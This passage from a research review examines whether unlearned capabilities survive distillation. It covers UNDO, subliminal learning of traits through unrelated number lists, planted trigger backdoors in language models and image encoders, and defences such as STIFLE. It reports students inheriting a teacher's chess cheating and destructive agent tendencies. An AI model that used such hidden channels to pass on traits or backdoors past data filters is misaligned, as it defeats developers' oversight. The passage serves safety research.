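Training on an unlearned teacher's predictions also differs slightly from training on filtered data. A student of the MaxEnt teacher is trained on Korean text and learns to favour no particular next token, while the filtered model is never trained on Korean at all. The student could in principle be more resistant to learning Korean later. *DETER* (2026) offers some support for this possibility. Its models were trained on data filtered to remove medical documents, with an extra step that suppressed medical learning during pretraining. At every model size, this more than doubled their resistance to later medical fine-tuning, compared with filtering alone or with RMU. A filtered model is still a sensible reference, but a student that is more resistant than the filtered model would have negative excess recovery.

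### Damaging the old weights instead of replacing them

Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for something in between. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), first unlearns the model, then damages a copy of it, and finally repairs the copy by distilling from the undamaged unlearned model. The damage follows the formula

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

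where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and N is a set of random weights like those used to start a new network. α sets the amount of damage, from 0 to 1, and β scales the noise.

When α is 0, the copy is identical to its teacher, so there is nothing to repair and any hidden content remains. When α and β are both 1, none of the old weights remain, and the method becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. In an intermediate case with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of −0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × (−0.2) = 0.188.

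The amount of noise mattered surprisingly little, and the method could work even with β = 0. In that case, the damage only multiplies every weight by 1 − α, which anyone could reverse by dividing, so the damage itself erases nothing. The repair must therefore remove the capability, as training moves the weights to a new arrangement that reproduces the teacher's outputs but need not restore anything the teacher doesn't express.

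Lee and colleagues stopped the repair when the student reached 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the compute used, and α = 0.2 already made a visible difference. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the Korean experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one.

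At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining takes. Weaker settings use less compute but provide less resistance. The team roughly estimates that 30% of the retraining compute gives about half of the resistance.

SAM trains a model so that small changes to its weights barely affect its outputs, and RepNoise adds noise to a model's features for forget-set text. Both used less compute than UNDO, but their resistance deteriorated considerably under stronger relearning attacks. UNDO, with α = 0.6 and a MaxEnt teacher, kept more of its resistance after both 40 and 500 steps.

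UNDO damages the weights used for English just as much as those used for Korean. If Chen and colleagues are right that it matters which weights change, targeting the damage at the weights used for the forget set might achieve the same resistance with less repair.

### The weaker result on hazardous knowledge

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They unlearned the model with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0, so every weight in the student started at three-quarters of its value in the unlearned model. They didn't train a student from random weights at this size.

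UNDO made both methods more resistant to relearning on both subjects, but the students scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between general ability and resistance, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the smaller experiments.

Gemma-2-2B originally scored 0.55 on MMLU. After damage and repair, it scored 0.49 with α = 0.25, 0.37 with α = 0.35, and 0.25, the guessing rate, with α = 0.6. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to too little repair. Google had trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, but the researchers could distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many, and had to substitute public web text, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations for the original data.

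If Gemma-2-2B needed the same share of its pretraining corpus as the small models did at α = 0.6, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, at least 1,300 times as many as it received. A large developer could afford that, and Lee and colleagues expect that such a developer would get better results. That is reasonable, but the evidence that the method can match data filtering so far comes from models of 100 and 300 million parameters.

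The WMDP attacks also show why one relearning test isn't enough. The researchers varied the text, its length and its format, and in some runs they shrank the weights by 5% before relearning. RepNoise resisted some of the other attacks fairly well but was much more vulnerable to those that shrank the weights first.

Nobody seems to have published a larger replication with students that start from random weights. The closest evidence is on the methods that distillation would have to improve on. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares RMU with several kinds of data filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, restoring the capability by fine-tuning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token filtering. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. To match filtering, a student distilled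 from a large RMU model would therefore have to improve on its teacher by more than Lee and colleagues' students had to.

*RepSelect* (2026), however, reports an unlearning method that uses no distillation but still resists further training, in three models of roughly 8 to 16 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, rival methods removed a tendency related to animal abuse just as well at first, but ten passes over relearning data completely reversed the removal. If this result holds up, editing the original weights may be more promising than oracle matching suggests.

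### Distilling an instruction into the original weights

Some methods use distillation but keep the old weights. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) makes its teacher by instructing a language model to respond as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. The student is the same model without the instruction, and it learns to match the teacher's 1,000 highest logits, but only for the first token of each answer. The forget set contains only 100 questions, 1,319 tokens in total, and no answers.

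They tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using 500 questions about the books and scoring the answers by word overlap with the correct ones:

| Model | Ordinary question | Question that says to ignore earlier instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.99 | 40.59 |
| Original with the instruction (teacher) | 4.52 | 37.62 |
| Student | 5.98 | 7.27 |

The student scored 61.45 on MMLU, compared with 61.46 for the original. A user's prompts can override the teacher's instruction, but the student has no such instruction to override.

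This is a good result for suppression, but the robustness tests Zhong and colleagues describe change only the prompt or the form of the question, not the weights. Their student starts from the same position as the Korean-trained student that relearned quickly. It also receives far less training, since it imitates one token per answer instead of the predictions for a whole corpus. Until someone trains it further on the books, it is safer to assume that it would relearn them quickly too.

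Zhong and colleagues' experiments support the point about poor teachers. When they gave the teacher the irrelevant instruction "Shorten your answer", the student still scored 27.58 on the Harry Potter questions. Telling the teacher to refuse every question left the student's score at 25.59 and cut its score on unrelated questions from 84.29 to 50.54. They also averaged the usual teacher's logits with those of two models unlearned by gradient ascent and NPO. The resulting student retained about twice as much Harry Potter knowledge as the ordinary student, and its MMLU score dropped to 45.43.

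### What the teacher's predictions still express

In a preliminary experiment, Lee's team skipped the unlearning and only left the forbidden examples out of the distillation data. The student still did well on the forget set, although it had never trained on any of it.

A student learns from the teacher's predictions, which contain more information than the text. Suppose a company has laboratories in Leeds and Lyon, and a developer deletes every sentence that mentions the one in Lyon. The sentence "The company's laboratory is in Leeds" remains. A teacher that knows about both laboratories might predict the last word of that sentence by giving Leeds a probability of 0.6 and Lyon 0.35. A model trained on the filtered text alone would learn only about Leeds, but a student trained on the teacher's probabilities would also learn about Lyon.

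More leaks this way when the permitted text closely resembles the forbidden text. The experiment that failed used simple children's stories, in which the permitted and forbidden passages have much the same contexts. Filtering the distillation data worked better for Korean, presumably because English sentences seldom lead the teacher to predict Korean words.

Applying unlearning to the teacher first stops this leak only if it also changes the teacher's predictions on harmless text. A method that reacts only to text resembling the forget set could leave Lyon's probability at 0.35 in the sentence about Leeds. In another of the team's tests with children's stories, the teacher had unlearned how to tell stories involving trees, but its student was still vulnerable to relearning.

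Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, measured this kind of leak in image classifiers. They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader ones, such as flowers. They divided the photographs into five groups, numbered 0 to 4, each with a different kind of flower, and did the same for the other broad classes. One student then learned from three teachers in turn. The first could classify groups 0 and 1, the second 0 and 2, and the third 0 and 3. The table gives the student's percentage accuracy after each teacher.

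| Groups the teacher knew | Groups the student trained on | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 37.8 | 45.3 | 36.9 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 35.3 |
| 0 and 3 | 0 | 32.0 | 39.1 | 33.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 4 | 77.2 | 49.0 | 48.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 4 | 43.3 | 80.1 | 46.6 |
| 0 and 3 | 0 and 4 | 49.4 | 57.6 | 77.8 |

The student never trained on groups 1, 2 or 3. With photographs from group 0 alone, it learned little about them from any teacher. Adding photographs from group 4, which none of the teachers knew, helped it learn much more. The teachers that didn't know group 3 provide a rough baseline for that group. The student scored 46.6% on it with two of those teachers, and 77.8% with the teacher that did know it. Most of that gain must have come from the teacher, since the student's photographs were the same throughout.

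Michel and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar pictures work because they make the teacher uncertain. When the teacher spreads probability across several classes, its output depends on much more of what it has learned than when it puts nearly all the probability on one. But the pictures can't be too unfamiliar. With the standard distillation loss, the student's average accuracy on groups 0 to 3 after distillation from all three teachers was 61.9% without extra pictures, 71.4% with group 4, 67.0% with photographs of birds and 59.8% with handwritten digits.

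These teachers hadn't unlearned anything, so the result is a warning about filtering only the student's data and doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding about unlearned teachers.

A student that recognises a new kind of flower might be generalising from flowers it has seen. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, rule out this explanation by training teachers to memorise random labels, so that knowing some labels doesn't help a student guess the others. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for part of the data could still often label the rest correctly.

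In the simplest case, the teacher scores an input by 3x₁ − 2x₂ and puts it in class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. A student trained on the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 3 and −2, can work out both weights and calculate that (1, 2) scores −1 and belongs to class B. The class labels alone wouldn't be enough, because weights of 3 and −1 also fit them but would put (1, 2) in class A.

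A linear classifier with d weights can memorise almost 2d random labels, but its exact scores on d independent inputs determine all its weights. In one test, a teacher with 1,600 weights memorised about 2,000 examples. A student trained on the teacher's scores for four-fifths of them correctly labelled at least 99% of the rest.

Behrens and Zdeborová found a weaker version of the effect in the language model GPT-2. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 20% of the sequences correctly labelled 21% of the others, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy on the remaining sequences rose to 52% when students were trained on half of them, and to 65% when they were trained on 80%. Teacher and student were both pretrained GPT-2 models, which may have helped, since shared starting weights also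 matter in subliminal learning.

One of their tests on smaller networks resembles the choice between filtering the data and unlearning the teacher. When they removed all of one class's inputs, the student still recognised that class at better than chance, because the teacher still assigned it some probability on other inputs. Removing the class from those probabilities too hurt the student's performance on it much more.

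The form of the teacher's outputs also matters. Distillation divides the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. A higher τ raises the smaller probabilities. Behrens and Zdeborová used τ = 20 for GPT-2. When τ is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the top answer. In an arithmetic task with τ = 0.1, the student's performance no longer depended on which teacher it had.

In the introduction's example of a team that trains a student on a million written answers, the student gets still less information per token, because each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. The removed capability should therefore return more slowly, but it should still return. If the teacher gives a removed answer a probability of 1%, that answer will appear about ten times in every thousand replies to the question. Lee and colleagues' students all learned from full probabilities, so their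 results don't show how much a student would learn from written answers alone.

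## Experiments on traits passed through unrelated data

In that example, the student learns the removed answer because somebody asks the teacher the question. But a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. If suppressed capabilities could be passed on this way, a student could acquire one even after a developer deleted every dangerous passage from its training data.

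### The number experiment and its controls

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the original procedure. They instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only answers that consist entirely of numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of these answers and ask it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

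The effect can be large. In a version reported in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), the original model named a cat in 8% of its answers when asked about an animal it loves. Students trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored cats did so in 42%.

Training on numbers could change a model's favourite animal regardless of their source, so researchers also train control students on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared the average change in each student's activations with the change that the instruction causes in the teacher. The two changes aligned closely in students trained on the instructed teacher's numbers, but their cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1 in the controls.

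In one control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's answers, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), this sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. In another control, Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher with a preference for owls, and the preference did not transfer. If the numbers had contained a code for "owl" that any model could read, the Qwen model should have picked it up.

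### Why copying numbers can teach something else

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the small change that gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of how fast each output on the unrelated inputs changes with each weight at θ₀. The trait then shifts those outputs by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

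δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ·δ = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. Suppose the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step on some loss, such as its error on questions about owls. Δ then points down that loss, so the student's step lowers it as well, although the student never trains on a question about owls. The one exception is when JΔ is zero, meaning that the trait leaves no trace in the unrelated outputs.

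A small example shows why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. Its number score is w₁ + w₂ and its owl score is w₂. The teacher learns to like owls by raising w₂ to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. A student that starts from (0, 0) and trains only to match the number score ends at (0.5, 0.5), so it has half the teacher's owl score. If the student's number score were w₁ − w₂, matching the teacher would take it to (0.5, −0.5), and it would dislike owls.

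The theorem covers only one small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows a whole training run of a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using the first ten outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and was trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

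The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit reading in 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. A very weak component therefore caused nearly all the transfer because it kept recurring.

Spare outputs on random noise transmit traits unusually easily. Zhang and Chen also tested a more ordinary channel, using networks that classify both digits and clothing. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students from the same base network to copy only its digit outputs on digit images. Two convolutional networks passed on practically none of the confusion. A very narrow fully connected network passed on about 41%, wider ones passed on less, and a simulated quantum network passed on 95%.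 So the theorem determines the direction of the first step, but the size of the effect depends on how much the trait changes the outputs that the student copies.

### From preferences to capabilities

A one-line instruction can make a model prefer owls, but most capabilities take training. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested traits that are harder to produce, using several Qwen models.

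For the first test, the team created a tiny neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. The function is arbitrary, so the language model could not have learned it in pretraining. The teacher trained on 50,000 examples of the function, after which its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the correct outputs (R² = 0.92). The teacher then generated 250,000 continuations of word lists and answered 10,000 general instructions. The team deleted everything that contained digits or words from the task. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, with digits and number words removed.

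The student reached an R² of 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best linear fit and 0 for always predicting the average, so it had learned part of the function's nonlinear shape. But this was the best result among three random functions. On the other two, students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear fits' scores of 0.27 and 0.26.

A student trained on the teacher's sampled words instead of its probabilities learned the format of the task but not the function. It scored 0.00, though it answered with four numbers every time, which the original model did on only 3 of 3,000 questions.

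The result was different when the task was counting the letters in a list of words. The original model could already do this, but poorly, and its accuracy rose after training on 11,000 ordinary answers sampled from a teacher that was good at counting. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions stayed at 26.6%. Restricting the adapters of both teacher and student to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, nearly doubled the gain.

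| Trait | What the student trained on | Original model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random function (R²) | Probabilities on unrelated text | almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Random function (R²) | Sampled unrelated text | almost no valid answers | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Letter counting, adapters on all layers | Sampled answers to general instructions | 27.3% | 44.1% | 97.6% |
| Letter counting, attention layers only | Sampled answers to general instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
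| French after a female name | Probabilities on number lists | – | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheating at chess | Probabilities on number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

Sampled text therefore strengthened a capability the student already had in part, but did not supply one it lacked. An unlearned model may well also retain the removed capability in weakened form.

In the French test, Dubiński and colleagues trained a backdoor into the teachers, which answered in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The students trained on about 90,000 number lists that contained no names or French. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name, so they had acquired the condition along with the behaviour. For female names that the teacher had not trained on, the rate was 20.2%.

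The three students behind that average scored 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. The team had kept only the half of the number lists most characteristic of the teacher, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. When they put adapters of the same rank on all layers instead of the attention layers alone, the rate never exceeded 1.0%. With sampled numbers, the backdoor appeared only after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate peaked at 17.0% and had dropped to 8.5% by the end of the run.

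Other experiments also find that conditional behaviour passes less easily than broad traits. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on number sequences inherited little of their teachers' refusal backdoors, which make a model refuse whenever a trigger appears. Students trained on logits could inherit substantially more. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a general tendency towards destructive actions survived data filtering, but a trigger-dependent version did not transfer. The teacher for the trigger-dependent version had learned its trigger only weakly, so the failure may be due more to the teacher than to the method of transfer.

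In the chess experiment, which had the simplest controls, the researchers made the teacher cheat by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Control students, trained on numbers from an unmodified model or from models with random vectors added, cheated in at most 7.3% of games. This makes it unlikely that the cheating teacher's students cheated merely because they were trained on numbers.

### Teachers and students from different bases

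Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether letter counting would transfer between two model families. A Nemotron student scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised the student's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task. Transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen had also failed, and the two results together suggested that the teacher and student must share a base model.

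Tang and colleagues tested that rule on Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open language models. Researchers can vary the starting weights, the order of the training data and the corpus separately in these families. The team fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal, trained students on numbers those teachers generated under many settings, and compared each student with a matched control. The released Pythia models that were supposed to differ in starting weights did not, so the team had to retrain two of them.

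In the table, a run counts as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The chance figure is the 95th percentile of the number of successes after randomly shuffling which students count as controls. The last three columns cover only successful runs and give the gain over the matched control in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs successful | Successes | Successes by chance | Median gain | 95th percentile | Largest gain |
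|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 5,806 | 258 | 35.3 | 86.1 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same start, different data order | 47% | 5,730 | 383 | 6.0 | 34.9 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different start, same data order | 16% | 957 | 264 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 5,010 | 586 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 907 | 62 | 9.6 | 30.2 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same start, different corpus | 37% | 785 | 101 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
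| OLMo: different start, same corpus | 48% | 501 | 61 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 767 | 101 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1,703 | 401 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 774 | 229 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 18.9 |

Every row is far above chance, so sharing a base is not necessary, but it still matters a great deal. In all eight rows where the models differ, fewer than half the runs succeeded, so the typical student did not beat the best control. The 0.8-point median for Pythia models that differ in both respects covers only the best 19% of runs. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models also tended to come after long training that made the students worse at ordinary language.

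The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of students and looked for any excess in the upper tail, whereas an experiment with one pair of models and a few runs could easily miss an effect of one or two points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that transfer between models becomes possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions, because meaning can leak through ordinary text more easily than through numbers.

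Tang and colleagues found more transfer between models when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the probabilities can leak the trait directly, because a teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" a little extra probability in many sentences. When the team removed animal names from the training objective, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

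Subliminal learning is therefore probably less of a concern than ordinary leakage for the team in the introduction that trains a much smaller model on a million of Zephyr's answers. A team that fine-tunes one Zephyr derivative on another's output has more reason to worry about it.

### What carries the trait

One early explanation of subliminal learning was that particular tokens are linked. In Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, telling a model to love the number 087 made it more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The output layer represents many thousands of tokens in far fewer dimensions, so raising one token's score can raise another's. But Blank and colleagues point out that later work found subliminal learning persists when training excludes linked tokens. That work traced most of the signal to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different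 numbers.

The order of the numbers may matter less in small models. Tang and colleagues recorded only how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Students trained on these lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues' shuffling had nearly the opposite result in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

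Blank and colleagues propose a mechanism inside the model. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed vector, known as a steering vector, to the teacher's activations. When they removed that vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Students that did acquire the trait had learned a vector closely aligned with the teacher's, and cancelling it removed more than half of the new behaviour. The vectors also predicted which traits would transfer, as preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect on the original model never did.

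This fits preferences well, but capabilities less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the random function, and it scored 0.39 on ordinary test inputs, about the same as the student's 0.38. When they shifted every input by 0.5, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. In letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the best student. But they added each vector at only one layer and one token, so steering at more layers or tokens might have done better.

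Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. In their experiments, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while transfer was weaker at very low and very high ranks. Neither preference transferred when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on context. One student trained under Qwen's standard system prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without it.

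Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all of a Pythia model's weights, and the digit networks used no adapters, so transfer does not require LoRA. The choice of rank and layers can still determine whether anyone notices the effect. The failure without the system prompt also matters for testing, because an evaluator who uses the wrong prompt could wrongly conclude that a student does not have the trait.

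Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work out the theorem for a network whose main and spare outputs read the same features. Let W_z and W_h be the weights of the main and spare heads. Let K measure how far a weight change that alters the features of a noise image also alters those of a real digit. If teacher and student each take one step, the student's main outputs on the digit change by

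Δz ≈ ηη_T MMᵀ(−∇ℓ), where M = W_z K W_hᵀ

η_T is the teacher's step size, and −∇ℓ is the direction that would reduce the error on the digit. Multiplying by MMᵀ can shrink or rotate that direction but never reverse it. MMᵀ is the same kind of kernel that predicts which facts return in a knowledge graph, except that here the shared weights connect two different heads.

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found that transfer doesn't require the student and teacher to start with the same hidden layers, whereas Li and colleagues conclude that a shared start is essential. They gave students new random hidden layers, or a different architecture, and still saw transfer as long as both output heads matched the teacher's. With a new random main head, accuracy stayed at chance. Matching the spare outputs had pulled the student's features towards the teacher's, but the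 main head could use those features only if it was compatible with them. A team that puts its own head on a student could train the head to fit the features, which would remove this obstacle.

These accounts mostly describe different parts of one process. The kernel gives the direction of training, a steering vector often approximates what the student learns, and the adapter settings affect how much of it the student can learn. None of these accounts requires the student's data to mention the trait.

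### Defences

Most published defences need to know which trait to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists several: leaving out the tokens that carry most of the signal, deleting the steering vector, and adding the teacher's instruction to the student's training examples so that the student can fit the data without absorbing the trait. A developer who has removed a known capability is better placed than most, because they know what to test for.

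Another defence, liminal training, keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training and then relaxes the constraint. This worked in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. The transfer sped up again as the constraint weakened.

Egan and colleagues' own method, STIFLE, looks for unknown traits. It fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. A trait should change the weights by much the same amount each time, while useful skills should vary with the task. The method therefore takes the average weight change and divides it, direction by direction, by how much the changes vary:

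û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 1, 3 and 5 along a skill's. The skill has the larger average, 3 against 1. After division by the variances, the trait scores 50 and the skill about 1.1.

An evaluator can then amplify the direction û to see what the model starts talking about, or subtract it. In tests on animal preferences across seven tasks, STIFLE identified the traits and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. A removed capability may be harder to find, since it could vary from dataset to dataset like any other skill. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a related check that compares a model's activations before and after training to show what it has learned.

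### A teacher that has unlearned the trait

All the teachers so far show their trait when prompted. The cat-loving teacher says it loves cats, and the letter-counting teacher counts letters. An unlearned teacher, however, fails the test for the removed capability, so these experiments do not show that it would pass the capability on. Searches found no published experiment testing this with an unlearned teacher and unrelated data.

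The theorem's prediction depends on the student's starting point. If the student starts as the original model, which still has the capability, the teacher differs from it only by the unlearning edit, so training the student to copy the teacher should push it towards losing the capability. If the student starts as a copy of the unlearned model, its probabilities already match the teacher's, so training it to match them has no effect.

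The risky case is a student that starts from a base that never had the content. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on private records, unlearns them, and uses the result to write unrelated training text for a fresh copy of the open model. Let A be the weight change from learning the records and E the change from unlearning them. The student's first step is now ηJᵀJ(A + E), and its overlap with A is

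η(‖JA‖² + JA·JE)

If unlearning hardly affects the outputs on unrelated text, JE is close to zero, and the overlap is about as large as it would be with a teacher that had never unlearned anything.

Adding a third weight to the two-weight example shows what could happen. The number score is still w₁ + w₂, and the score for recalling the records is w₂ − w₃. Learning the records raises the teacher's w₂ to 1. Unlearning then raises w₃ to 1, which returns the recall score to 0 but leaves the number score at 1. A student that starts with all weights at zero and learns to match the number score ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its recall score is 0.5, although its teacher's is 0, because it has copied part of the increase in w₂ and none of the increase in w₃ that suppressed recall.

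Real models may not behave like this. The argument covers only one small step, and an unlearning method that disturbs the whole model would also change its answers on unrelated text. The argument applies even less to content learned during pretraining, because the only base that never had that content may be a set of random weights, far from the teacher. Lee and colleagues distilled unlearned teachers into students that started from random weights, and these students mostly resisted relearning even though they trained on the original corpus.

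Two results still make the question worth testing. First, a student model's answers can reveal more than its teacher's. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model that becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. When the model was asked directly about this quirk, its answers acknowledged it 22.5% of the time. Students trained on its replies to single messages, where the escalation cannot appear, acknowledged the quirk in over 80% of cases. However, the teacher still had the quirk in long conversations, so the quirk had not been removed.

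A teacher can also pass on a concept while expressing the opposite attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues instructed teachers to hate cats, and their students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as the students of cat-loving teachers. But students of owl-hating teachers never named owls as their favourite. A teacher that hates cats still has cats in its instructions, whereas thorough removal of a capability would leave nothing comparable.

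To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune a base model on invented facts, unlearn them, and have the unlearned model write number lists or answer unrelated questions. They would then train one group of fresh copies of the base model on that text, a second group on text from a teacher that never learned the facts, and a third on text from the teacher before unlearning. These groups would supply U, R and O for the excess-recovery formula. The researchers should measure relearning speed as well as direct answers, because a student might inherit features for the facts without being able to state them. They would also need to train some students on probabilities and others on sampled text, because the two kinds of student behaved so differently on the random function.

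The algebra also points to a simpler risk for anyone who builds on an unlearned model. If the student is the unlearned model and the teacher is the original, the difference between them is the unlearning edit in reverse. Training the student on harmless text from the original should then move it back towards the removed capability. None of the experiments above tests this, although developers often fine-tune a model on text from closely related models.

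## Planted backdoors as a test of inheritance

Many of the experiments so far lack a good reference model, a problem that backdoors avoid. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a white square in the corner of a photograph. The researcher plants the backdoor in a copy of a clean encoder (a base model that turns images into features) and uses the original as the reference. The planted behaviour is also precise enough that the researcher can count how often it occurs.

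Researchers usually report the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that a classifier assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the classifier labels correctly. If planting the backdoor doesn't change clean accuracy, a downstream team that tests only ordinary images won't detect the backdoor.

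A clean classifier can have an attack success rate above zero. Some researchers put the trigger on every test image, including those that already belong to the target class, so with ten equally common classes a perfect classifier scores 10%. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the target-class images, so a perfect classifier scores 0%.

### From BadNets to BadEncoder

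*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) ran the first transfer test. It planted a backdoor in a classifier for American traffic signs, then retrained the classifier on Swedish ones. The trigger still reduced accuracy on the Swedish signs by about 25% on average.

In 2019, Yao and colleagues introduced latent backdoors, which target a class in the downstream team's task. The attacker plants the backdoor in a teacher classifier, and a student classifier built from that teacher for the downstream task inherits the behaviour.

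In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) planted the backdoor in the encoder. Their altered encoder gives any image with the trigger much the same features as an image from the target class, and gives ordinary images almost the same features as before. The downstream team freezes the encoder and trains a new classifier on clean, correctly labelled images. If the target class is "truck", the classifier learns to associate that class's features with trucks, so it also labels images with the trigger as trucks.

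The table gives their results as percentages. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, contains images of everyday objects and animals. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Encoder trained on | New task | Success, clean encoder | Success, backdoored encoder | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.8 | 98.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
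| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.5 | 99.1 | 58.5 | 69.3 |
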